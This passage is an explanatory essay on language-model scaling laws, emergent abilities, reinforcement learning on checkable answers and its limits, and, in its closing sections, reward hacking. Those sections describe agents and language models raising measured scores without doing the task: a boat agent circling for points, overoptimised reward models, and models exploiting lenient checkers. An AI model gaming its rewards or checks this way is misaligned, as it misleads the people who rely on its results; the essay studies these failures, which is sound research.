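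Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00, only 0.03 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which was over seven points higher than Gopher. Small differences in loss add up across tokens, so an advantage of 0.026 per token makes a 100-token passage about 13 times as probable.

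Improvement takes a lot of computation, though. Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 above the corrected *E*. Halving that gap takes about seven times as many parameters and seven times as much text, and therefore about fifty times as much computation.

*E* is extrapolated from a fitted curve, and nobody has observed a model anywhere near it, so it can't simply be read as the score of a perfect intelligence. Its value also applies only to one body of text, cut into tokens in one way. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to C4, a different collection of web pages, and got an *E* of about 1.87. The curve may not extend very far either. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), it describes the original runs well but predicts larger runs poorly, and the error grows with the difference in computing power.

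### What scaling needs, and what it buys

Engineers also have to work for smooth improvement. Simply enlarging a network often fails, and more computing power reliably lowers the loss only when several conditions hold at once.

The objective must keep rewarding better models. Next-token prediction does this because a model can lower its loss on new text only by predicting that text better, whereas a network that sorts pictures of cats from dogs can stop learning once it has found a few distinguishing features. The data must also contain regularities at every level of difficulty, repeated often enough to learn. Random noise contains no regularities, and a model would soon learn all the ones in a children's primer.

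The architecture must keep signals from growing or fading too much as they pass through many layers. A signal that grew 10% stronger at each of 100 layers would come out almost 14,000 times as strong, and one that grew 10% weaker at each would almost disappear. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, has to stay stable over a very long run. Its settings can also mislead researchers. Before Chinchilla, developers had followed advice to put most of any extra budget into larger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues blame this partly on experiments that used the same schedule of step sizes for short and long runs, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Thousands of chips also have to work together without subtle faults. A bug that leaks a little information about the next token may do no harm in a small model but ruin a large one that learns to exploit it.

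People had to discover and arrange all this. But it is general-purpose engineering, which is consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson, so it counts against the third reading of "enough" only if we are strict enough to call such engineering an addition.

The choice of data is a more awkward case, because it determines what the objective rewards. Suppose one token in 10,000 in a web collection belongs to a mathematical proof. A model that halved its loss on proofs, from 1.0 to 0.5, would lower its average loss by only 0.00005. Learning the conventions of one more kind of internet forum might lower it more. While a model is still learning to spell, better prediction helps with everything. At larger scale, the changes that most reduce average loss are increasingly different from those that most improve mathematical ability. A developer who wants a model to be good at mathematics therefore puts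 more mathematics in the training text. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the developer has decided which abilities it will favour.

The Chinchilla law predicts a model's loss on a body of text, but not its ability at a particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell in only 18 of them (39%). In the rest, performance got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly. On one question-answering task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

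The loss is still useful. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of the remaining trouble to averaging. It trains a network to forecast results on 66 tasks from the losses on individual tokens, and this network beat the usual formulas based on average loss by 44%. That fits the example of the proofs, where averaging removed most of the information in the individual losses.

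### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A further problem was that nobody would have predicted GPT-3's 80% on three-digit addition from the scores of the next-largest model in the series. That model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only half the time and scored less than 10% on every harder kind of sum. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ..." (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025).

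Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily with size. At 50% per digit, it gets 3% of the sums right. At 70% it gets 17%, at 90% it gets 59%, and at 99% it gets 95%. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though accuracy per digit improves gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalises this. If a model passes whenever a continuous score *Z* exceeds a threshold τ, the pass rate P(*Z* > τ) can change sharply although the distribution of *Z* moves smoothly.

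This explains some jumps but apparently not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on two large exams by the probability they gave to the correct answer, a measure with no threshold. Scores still improved only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure, so whether a model acquires such a skill can depend partly on chance.

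The test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count jumps also seems too strict. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would not have qualified as emergent under it. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attributes some jumps to the choice of metric but also reports sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside networks during training.

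*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes another deflationary account, in which Lu and colleagues attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to learning from examples in the prompt, combined with memory and knowledge of language. That may well be right, but nobody built the ability to learn from examples into the models either.

Whether the recipe is enough depends fairly little on whether an ability arrives gradually or in a jump, provided it arrives. The dispute matters more for forecasting, because a model's failure today is weak evidence that a larger one will fail, and a smooth loss curve does little to show that any particular ability will appear.

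### The supply of text

Halving Chinchilla's gap above *E* would take about 10 trillion tokens, halving it again would take nearly 70 trillion, and halving it a third time would take about 480 trillion. The amount of human writing grows much more slowly than that.

Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) is written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic expects high-quality text to run out within a year and calculates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more of it than exists. The believer expects models to generate useful training material themselves, known as synthetic data. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2040, but thought the outlook poor if synthetic data failed. Progress did not stop when the sceptic expected. Developers now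 select text much more carefully, pay experts to write down solutions to hard problems and train on material produced by other models. This has eased the shortage, but it relies on more than adding more of the same data.

Larger networks learn more from each token, but the Chinchilla formula suggests that size can make up for missing text only to a limited extent. If *N* is infinite, the formula's term for limited size falls to zero, and a model could match Chinchilla's loss with about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, a reduction of about seven times. A LessWrong essay, *scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized*, puts the reduction at roughly ten times and compares it with people's advantage over language models, which it estimates at between 1,000 and a million times.

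*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* finds most of the usual explanations for that advantage weak. One is that people take in a great deal through their senses, but those born blind or deaf often have normal reasoning ability. Branwen suspects that networks memorise too readily and so settle for shortcuts. To prevent this, the paper proposes training an enormous network, with perhaps 100 trillion parameters, on only about 100 million words, using large and varying steps that keep knocking it out of easy solutions. Branwen rates this idea "unlikely". If something like it worked, the shortage of text would matter much less, and the addition to scaling would be a new way of training a general-purpose learner.

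### Does imitating people cap ability?

A more basic objection would remain even with more text. A model trained to predict human writing does best by reproducing what people write, including their mistakes. If a textbook prints a clumsy proof, a model that expected an elegant one has a higher loss than one that expected what was printed. The objective therefore does not reward surpassing the writers, and critics infer that a base model's ability can't exceed the writers'.

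Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A web page might give the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. Its author started with the primes and only had to multiply them, but a model predicting the page in order has to factor the product. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore have abilities that no human has. Such passages are rare, however, so learning to predict them would hardly improve a real model's overall predictions.

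A base model can also outdo its sources in simpler ways. It draws on more subjects than any person could study. If 60% of writers answer a question correctly and the rest make different mistakes, a model that always picks the most probable answer is right every time. This method fails when most writers make the same mistake or when nobody has answered the question.

In practice there does seem to be a limit, though not a sharp one. In Go, imitating experts produced a weaker player than self-play did. Patel's sceptic argues that Einstein was intelligent because he could arrive at relativity, and that a system that has learned relativity from books has not shown that it could have done the same. Both points suggest that predicting text is a poor way to train discovery, since the written record contains mostly finished results and few of the failed attempts that led to them, but neither proves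 that a base model could never discover anything.

### Pretraining in 2026

An early dissenting essay on LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that bigger successors to GPT-3 would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. The mathematics and programming that language models can now do refute this prediction. It could still be right about pretraining alone, though, because developers have also changed much else since then, above all by adding reinforcement learning.

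Pretraining has changed as well. Branwen's 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, predicted that Chinchilla would end the race to build ever larger dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers train smaller models for much longer because they are cheaper to run. Few would now simply enlarge a network and train it on more of the web, and some of the progress that people credit to scale comes from better data.

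Even so, next-token prediction remains the first stage of training. Branwen's later essay says that it "clearly works (and continues to work)", but argues that the simple explanation of why it works is incomplete. Patel's believer gives a practical reason for keeping it. Trial and error can reinforce a long proof that a model gets right once in a hundred attempts, but a network starting from random weights would never produce a correct proof to reward.

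## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

A base model may solve a hard problem only once in many attempts. If a program can recognise the successful attempt, further training can make similar attempts more common. A reward from such a program is a *checkable reward*. The program might compare a final answer with the known solution, run code against tests, or check a formal proof. These rewards give a language model a definite result, as a board game does, and training on them has become a central stage in building the leading models.

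### Learning from a group of answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from its own base model and trained a model called R1-Zero without showing it any worked solutions after pretraining. Each training step had three parts:

1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, setting out its reasoning before the final answer.
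2. A program checked every answer and gave a reward for a correct result, along with a reward for keeping to the required format.
3. The training procedure compared each answer with the other answers to the same question. It then raised the probability of those that beat the group's average and lowered the probability of the rest.

The comparison uses a number called the *advantage*. If the answers in a group have rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>G</sub>*, the advantage of answer *i* is

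$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers, only correctness counts, and only the first answer is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other results give other advantages:

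| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct answer. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, each scores the same as the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

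The procedure then adjusts the model's weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\bigl(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)-\beta D.$$

Here ρ<sub>*i*</sub> is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. Making the correct answer in the example 1.1 times as probable raises its term from 1.73 to 1.91. The clip function removes any gain from making a good answer more than 1 + ε times as probable in one round, which keeps a few lucky answers from changing the model too much. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a recent copy of itself, and the small constant β discourages it from moving too far.

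As with MENACE, success strengthens every step that led to it, including the bad ones. Michie's later program compared each result with the average of past results. DeepSeek instead compares each answer's result with those of other answers to the same question, which also accounts for how hard the question is.

In results published in early 2025, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, during which it wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its answers grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

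### Search at the time of use

A longer answer gives a model room to search, because it can try one approach, reach a contradiction, and go back to try another within the same text. AlphaZero's designers wrote its search procedure, whereas R1-Zero learned to search as part of its policy. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200 of training.

A model can also write many separate answers to the same question. Without a checker, the user can pick the answer that appears most often, which may be right even if most answers are wrong. Taking the most common answer raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. With a checker, one correct answer is enough, so a model that solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred.

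In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to observe this kind of search. They trained small language models on human games, then on examples that wrote out several possible continuations of a position as branches of a tree. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move was right. The models learned to consider more and better moves but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. The researchers' examples had supplied the tree format. R1-Zero had no such examples, although its pretraining text presumably contained many people correcting themselves.

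### An S-shaped curve

Reinforcement learning can take a lot of computing power, and its returns diminish. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled the share of correct answers *R* after an amount of computation *C* as

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting score and *A* is now the ceiling, the score that unlimited training would approach. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the computation that achieves half of the possible gain, and *B* determines how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 0.20, its ceiling is 0.60 and *C*<sub>mid</sub> is 2,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Its score then develops as follows:

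| GPU-hours | Score if *B* = 1 | Score if *B* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8,000 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 32,000 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The larger *B* gets the model to its ceiling sooner but does not raise the ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues tested many design choices on a model with 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. Changing the update formula raised the ceiling, and computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised it. Other choices mainly affected speed. These included how to scale the advantages, how to average over answers, and whether the model keeps writing new answers while its weights are updating.

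Some choices can affect both the speed of training and its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues class the selection of practice questions as a choice that affects speed, yet in their own test, dropping questions that the model already got right 90% of the time also raised the ceiling. They then combined the best options into one recipe and reversed them one at a time. Most reversals slowed training but left the ceiling about the same. A change that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may therefore do little to raise the ceiling of a good one.

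The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely matched the results up to 100,000. Its ceiling was only about 0.61, even though the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions. More computing power alone would not have improved that model much with the same recipe, but a larger model outperformed it with a sixth of the training computation. This supports the view that scaling works, but the model has to be scaled too, and people also have to improve the recipe.

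The ceiling is less certain than the predictions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula that has no ceiling and adds the same gain for every tenfold increase in computation. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the range used to fit them. When the researchers nearly doubled the computation, a model training on mathematics followed the simpler formula more closely, while one training on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

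### Selecting abilities or creating them

R1-Zero may have improved because training taught it to solve problems that its base model could not, or because training made it reliably produce solutions that the base model already produced occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

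Take a test with two problems. A base model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second:

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to somebody who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more problems.

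In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead at small *k*, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at *k* = 128. To check for lucky guesses, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge.

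Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was already likely to write the answers the trained model gave. They concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make a model better at finding solutions within its existing range. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions did extend its range. The pattern for reinforcement learning has held up in newer models. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

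*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all 16 attempts at it in 72% of training rounds, so it usually learns nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, its successes on other problems change which strategies it tends to use. Cheng and colleagues classified the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions, and found that training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. The trained model may no longer solve problems that need a strategy it now rarely uses.

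Evidence on the other side came from ProRL, a 2025 project at NVIDIA that trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer on a mixture of tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, about 2,000 steps of training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. But *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included several of the ProRL researchers, reports that performance levelled off after about 3,000 steps. Sampling 512 answers per question instead of 16 restarted the improvement. For a problem that a model solves once in 200 attempts, this raises the chance of at least one success from 8% to 92%.

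The sample size matters because "already in the base model" is a matter of degree. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would write almost any proof. MENACE's training likewise changed only the proportions of the coloured beads already in its boxes, yet it learned to play. A model should therefore count as able to do something only if it can do it in a practical number of attempts.

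In that sense, changing probabilities can create an ability. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a base model gets each one right with probability 10%. It would find the whole proof once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, which is effectively never. If practice on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 90%, the model finds the proof in 12% of its attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on solvable sub-tasks can build long chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

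### The importance of a first success

Several experiments in 2026 examined when this happens. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 27415, the first operation gives 74152 and the second then gives 04152. The models had to apply sequences of two to four operations and received a reward only if every step was right.

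One of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, performed each operation perfectly on its own. Its ability to learn combinations by reinforcement depended on how many worked combinations it had seen beforehand:

| Worked combinations seen | pass@1 before and after | pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 100 | 6%, 45% | 18%, 48% |
| 300 | 75%, 99% | 89%, 100% |

With no examples, the model never produced a complete solution, so it never received a reward. With 100, it succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then greatly increased its reliability and the range of problems it could solve. Another model, Gemma, reached 48% without any worked combinations. Qu found that Gemma had happened to solve 6 of the 2,000 training questions before reinforcement learning, and those rare successes were apparently enough for the training to build on. These are toy tasks, but they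 let Qu control exactly what each model had learned.

Cheng and colleagues saw a similar effect in a planning task that their base model rarely solved. Training on mathematics raised the model's pass@1 on that task from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%, but lowered its pass@1024 on AIME 2024. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiment, training on easy puzzles mostly strengthened moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

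Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that made a trained model better. They had a base model generate answers to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. The base model alone solved 10.0% of problems per attempt, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. Making the base model begin with the trained model's preferred opening word, "Alright", raised its score to 13.2%.

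Concentrating the base model's probability on the answers it already favoured brought no consistent gain on AIME, so those few tokens did more than strengthen its existing preferences. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model, so a model can become more accurate without losing that much variety. In this case the base model could carry out most of the reasoning but made poor decisions at a few important points.

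The two camps therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the result depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do. When the model often succeeds, training mainly selects among solutions it can already produce. When it rarely succeeds, training can build new solutions, and when it never succeeds, training has no correct answers to reinforce. Taking more samples is a remedy for this last case that needs only computing power, while worked examples and a better base model require additional data, which usually come from people.

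### Results by the end of 2026

By December 2026, language models could solve problems far harder than those in school contests. They were scoring near the maximum on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI had published new results on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies.

The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November after working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper, and that the next day independent mathematicians verified every step with several proof-checkers. Alpöge also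 tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the work from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

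Nobody had written a proof for Claude to imitate, so the result is strong evidence that a system built on human text can do more than reproduce what people already know. It is weaker evidence that the method works without people, since a mathematician chose the problem and steered the search. A finished proof also cannot show how much of Claude's success came from pretraining, from reinforcement learning or from the amount of searching it did on this problem. Neither can a benchmark score or a new algorithm, so none of these results can settle the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds.

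### What people still supply

The pretrained model is the largest contribution from outside the reward, because without it there would be almost no correct answers to reward. A network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular ten-token answer once in 10<sup>50</sup> attempts. Shen and colleagues call learning from experience alone "not yet practical" for reasoning in language. In their chess models, lower pretraining loss strongly predicted better results after reinforcement learning. However, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose as total compute grew, from 5% to 32% for their smallest model in this comparison.

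People also supply the tasks and the checkers. A checker that compares answers with a list can only train a model on problems that somebody has already solved. Proof checkers and program tests can reward a solution that nobody has seen before, so these are much more useful for discovery. But somebody still has to state the theorem or write tests that capture what the program should do, and a model may learn to pass a bad test without doing the task.

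It is less obvious whether thousands of such tasks amount to one fixed objective, but mathematically they can. Yue and colleagues write the objective as the expected reward on a question drawn from a given collection, which is a single number. If developers choose the questions and checkers before training and don't change them, that objective is fixed. Khatri and colleagues drop questions that have become too easy, which changes which questions the model trains on but not what counts as a correct answer.

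In a longer project, developers may add harder tasks when a model has mastered the old ones, or repair a checker that it has learned to exploit. The objective then changes in response to what the system learns, and people help to improve the system. Even a fixed collection of tasks differs from the proposal by Silver and colleagues, who expected one simple reward in a rich environment to require many abilities that nobody had listed. A collection of mathematics, programming and science questions lists the abilities, at least roughly, and much of the breadth of the result is due to the people who compiled it.

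### Tasks without a checker

The lack of checkers for other tasks would matter much less if training on checkable tasks improved performance on them too. Cheng and colleagues tested how far such gains spread by training two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not consistently help on other tasks. These tests also had answers that a program could score, so the results provide little direct evidence about essays, advice or judgement.

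Training on checkable answers alone left R1-Zero weak at writing and general questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one line of reasoning. To make the more widely useful R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, further training on examples that included writing, and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered measured performance, but people preferred the result.

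DeepSeek trained a second model to score answers for helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. The second model can score an essay or a piece of advice, but its score is a prediction of quality and can be wrong in ways that a proof checker's result cannot. DeepSeek used these scores as rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could teach the main model to get higher scores without giving better answers.

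## When the score rises without the competence

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent never finished the race. Instead, it found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

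This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without doing what the designers wanted it to measure. The learning had worked. As DeepMind (2020) explained, the points for targets had made going in circles the best policy instead of racing, so a better learner would only have circled more efficiently.

Stronger optimisation makes such outcomes more likely. Suppose that one in 10,000 strategies for the boat exploits a loophole by circling, and that circling scores higher than any strategy that races. A search that tries 100 strategies at random has a 1% chance of finding the loophole, and otherwise settles on the best racing strategy it has tried. A search that tries 10,000 finds the loophole 63% of the time, and one that tries 50,000 finds it 99% of the time. More computing power can't correct this, because the circling boat scores higher on the only measure the search has.

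### Measuring the turning point

DeepSeek trained R1 on a learned reward only briefly, to limit reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had measured how such hacking develops. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this model's comparisons of pairs of answers to train other reward models, most of them much smaller, and then optimised a language model against these imperfect copies.

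They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the copy picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

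Here α reflects the early gains from optimisation, and β determines how strongly further optimisation pulls the true reward back down. For best-of-*n*, *d*² is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
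| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The slope of the true reward is α − 2β*d*, so the reward peaks at *d* = α/2β = 2, or about 150 answers, where it equals α²/4β = 1. Beyond that point the copy's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao and his colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but holds water?" A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers, and a confused description of a tornado highest among 100. From the first answer to the second, the small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the true reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, though, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 answers was a passable one about potholes.

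Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. The language model's size mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so their result is weak evidence about much larger models.

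The pattern has held up in later work. *Direct alignment* methods adjust a language model to people's preferences without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula describes them well too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

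$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

So the useful amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. In the experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak reward followed this curve closely, though plain log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model instead of training it, so real training runs may differ. But the theoretical upper limit doesn't depend on the method, because it comes from how much information the comparisons contain about what people want, which more computing power doesn't increase.

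### Why safe substitutes are rare

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a designer can use a simple reward that leaves out some details but never misleads. In their terms, the true reward represents the designer's actual preferences, and the proxy is the reward the agent receives. The pair is *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

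Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can occur as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all, because the omitted kitchen is worth one point and can cancel out at most one room that the proxy counts.

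This safety disappears if the robot can act with intermediate probabilities:

| Policy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic with probability 60%, and nothing else | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean the attic with probability 50%, and always the kitchen | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Skalse and his co-authors prove that a proxy reward will generally favour the worse policy in at least some comparisons. If an agent can vary its action probabilities slightly in every direction, this can be ruled out only if the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good.

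The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward defines one uphill direction in the space of those frequencies. If two rewards have different uphill directions, some small step increases one expected reward and decreases the other. Such a step is still possible among nearly optimal policies. With a finite list of policies, some proxies that differ from the true reward are unhackable, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies. But a neural network adjusts probabilities continuously, so a finite list rarely describes what it can learn. The 2026 paper also proves a similar theorem about agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world.

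The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts every reversal, however small and however unlikely the agent is to encounter it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the definition as too restrictive and calls for a threshold for how far the true reward must fall before it counts as hacking. The theorem therefore shows that almost every proxy can go wrong somewhere, but not how often real agents encounter these failures.

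### Cheating in recent systems

When developers train language models on checkable rewards, the checker may accept some wrong answers (hacks). Suppose it accepts 40% of a model's answers and half of those are hacks, so 20% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 90% but hacks grow to 85% of accepted answers, only 13.5% of all answers are correct. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), acceptance likewise rose while correctness fell throughout the recorded training when hacks initially made up half of the accepted answers, but both rose when hacks initially made up a tenth.

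*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) suggests why the starting point matters. A model uses the same weights for every question, so rewarding a stock answer to one question makes it more likely on others. Training strengthens a stock answer, roughly, if the checker accepts it on a larger share of questions than the model currently passes. A stock answer accepted on 30% of questions will become more common in a model that passes 20% of them, and less common in one that passes 60%. Training can therefore reduce cheating in a model that already answers many questions honestly, which counts against the idea that a more capable learner always hacks more. A better checker also helps. In the medical and scientific tasks of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a stronger checker reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

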